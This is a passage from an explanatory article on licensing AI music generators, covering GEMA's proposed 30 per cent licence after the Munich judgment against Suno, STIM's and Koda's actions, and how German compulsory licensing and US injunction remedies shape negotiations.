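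The licence GEMA wants goes further than the Munich judgment, which found that Suno had copied six recognisable songs. It would also charge for the later use of tracks that resemble no existing song, and songwriters have no claim to those under ordinary copyright law. GEMA justifies the charge by saying that AI music competes with the human work that made it possible. Suno could accept this fairness argument as part of a deal, but a court would need another legal basis to impose the charge.

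GEMA acknowledged before the judgment that the licence was "not yet established on the market". According to Bristows, GEMA launched PLAI, a licensed dataset of around 178,000 sound files, in July 2026. Suno could not build its generator from PLAI, because GEMA intends the dataset for tools that help musicians with tasks such as analysis and transcription, not for services that generate new music.

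STIM, GEMA's Swedish counterpart, launched its own AI licence in September 2025. Licensees pay fees and a share of their revenue, and must use software that traces their outputs back to the songs that influenced them. If the tracing works, STIM can pay the writers whose songs contributed most. Udio's chief executive thinks such tracing is very difficult and perhaps impossible, so the payments may depend on estimates that songwriters cannot easily check.

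Complete Music Update reports that the Danish society Koda has also taken legal action against Suno. A Danish court would apply the same EU rules on reproduction and data mining but would not have to follow the Munich court's interpretation. Koda also cannot rely on the German statute that allowed GEMA to sue over training in America. Koda's case could still strengthen GEMA's position, because Suno would gain less by withdrawing from Germany if it also lost in Denmark.

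### Collective licences and private deals

| | GEMA's licence | A label's private deal |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Compositions that GEMA represents | Recordings the label selects, sometimes with compositions from its publishing business |
| Who can get it | Any company offering a music generator in Germany | Companies the label chooses |
| Who sets the price | GEMA proposes a standard rate, which a user can challenge | The two companies, in secret |
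| Who gets paid | Songwriters and publishers, under GEMA's distribution rules | The label, which pays artists under their contracts |

Suno would need both kinds of licence to run a service without legal risk, so GEMA's 30 per cent would be only part of the licensing cost. If the owners of the recordings also received 30 per cent, Suno would have 40 per cent left for computing, staff and everything else.

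GEMA represents its own members and, in Germany, over two million other rights owners from around the world, so one contract could cover far more songwriters than Suno could negotiate with individually. LG München I notes that GEMA, STIM and the British society PRS already license online music across Europe through a joint organisation. They could probably offer a joint AI licence too. But according to Complete Music Update, publishers probably control the rights needed for AI training on British and American songs.

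GEMA is also less certain to hold the AI rights of all its members than it suggests. It says members transferred these rights under their standard contracts, which also cover types of use not yet known. Yet for the Suno case it had songwriters and publishers sign supplementary agreements whose stated purpose was "to avoid any legal uncertainty". A developer that pays 30 per cent will want a guarantee that no songwriter can later sue it, claiming that GEMA never had the right to license their song.

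The biggest difference between GEMA and a record label is that the label can refuse to license its music. German law requires a collecting society to license its rights to anyone on reasonable terms. If the two sides disagree about the price, the user can pay the undisputed part, deposit the rest and use the music while an arbitration board or a court decides what is reasonable. Suno could therefore probably challenge GEMA's 30 per cent rate without giving up its German service. It can't do this with Universal, which can insist that Suno stop offering downloads or refuse to license it at any price.

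### How the remedies affect the negotiations

Little public evidence so far suggests that the Munich judgment has changed Suno's behaviour. GEMA says Suno did not respond to repeated licensing requests before the lawsuit. Complete Music Update wrote that the prospect of further litigation in Europe might make Suno more likely to seek deals. Suno announced partnerships with BMG and Believe a few weeks after the judgment, but it had been planning licensed models since the previous year, so the timing does not show that GEMA's victory led to the partnerships.

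The disclosure order may prove more useful to GEMA in negotiations than the prohibitions. Enforcing it costs less than half as much as enforcing a single prohibition and would not interrupt Suno's service, so GEMA would risk much less if it lost on appeal. Even if it lost, GEMA would still know what the disclosure had revealed about Suno's revenue.

If GEMA cannot use the order to stop Suno from training in the United States, Suno's worst likely outcome is losing its German customers. Suno would then have no financial reason to pay GEMA more for a German licence than those customers are worth, unless it expected other European collecting societies to win similar cases.

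The labels can threaten Suno's whole business because an American judge could, besides awarding damages, issue an injunction under the *eBay* test and order the destruction of infringing copies. Universal's licence to Udio would help Suno argue that money is an adequate remedy. Universal could answer that it licensed Udio only on condition that the songs stay inside the service, and that no payment from Suno would give Universal that control.
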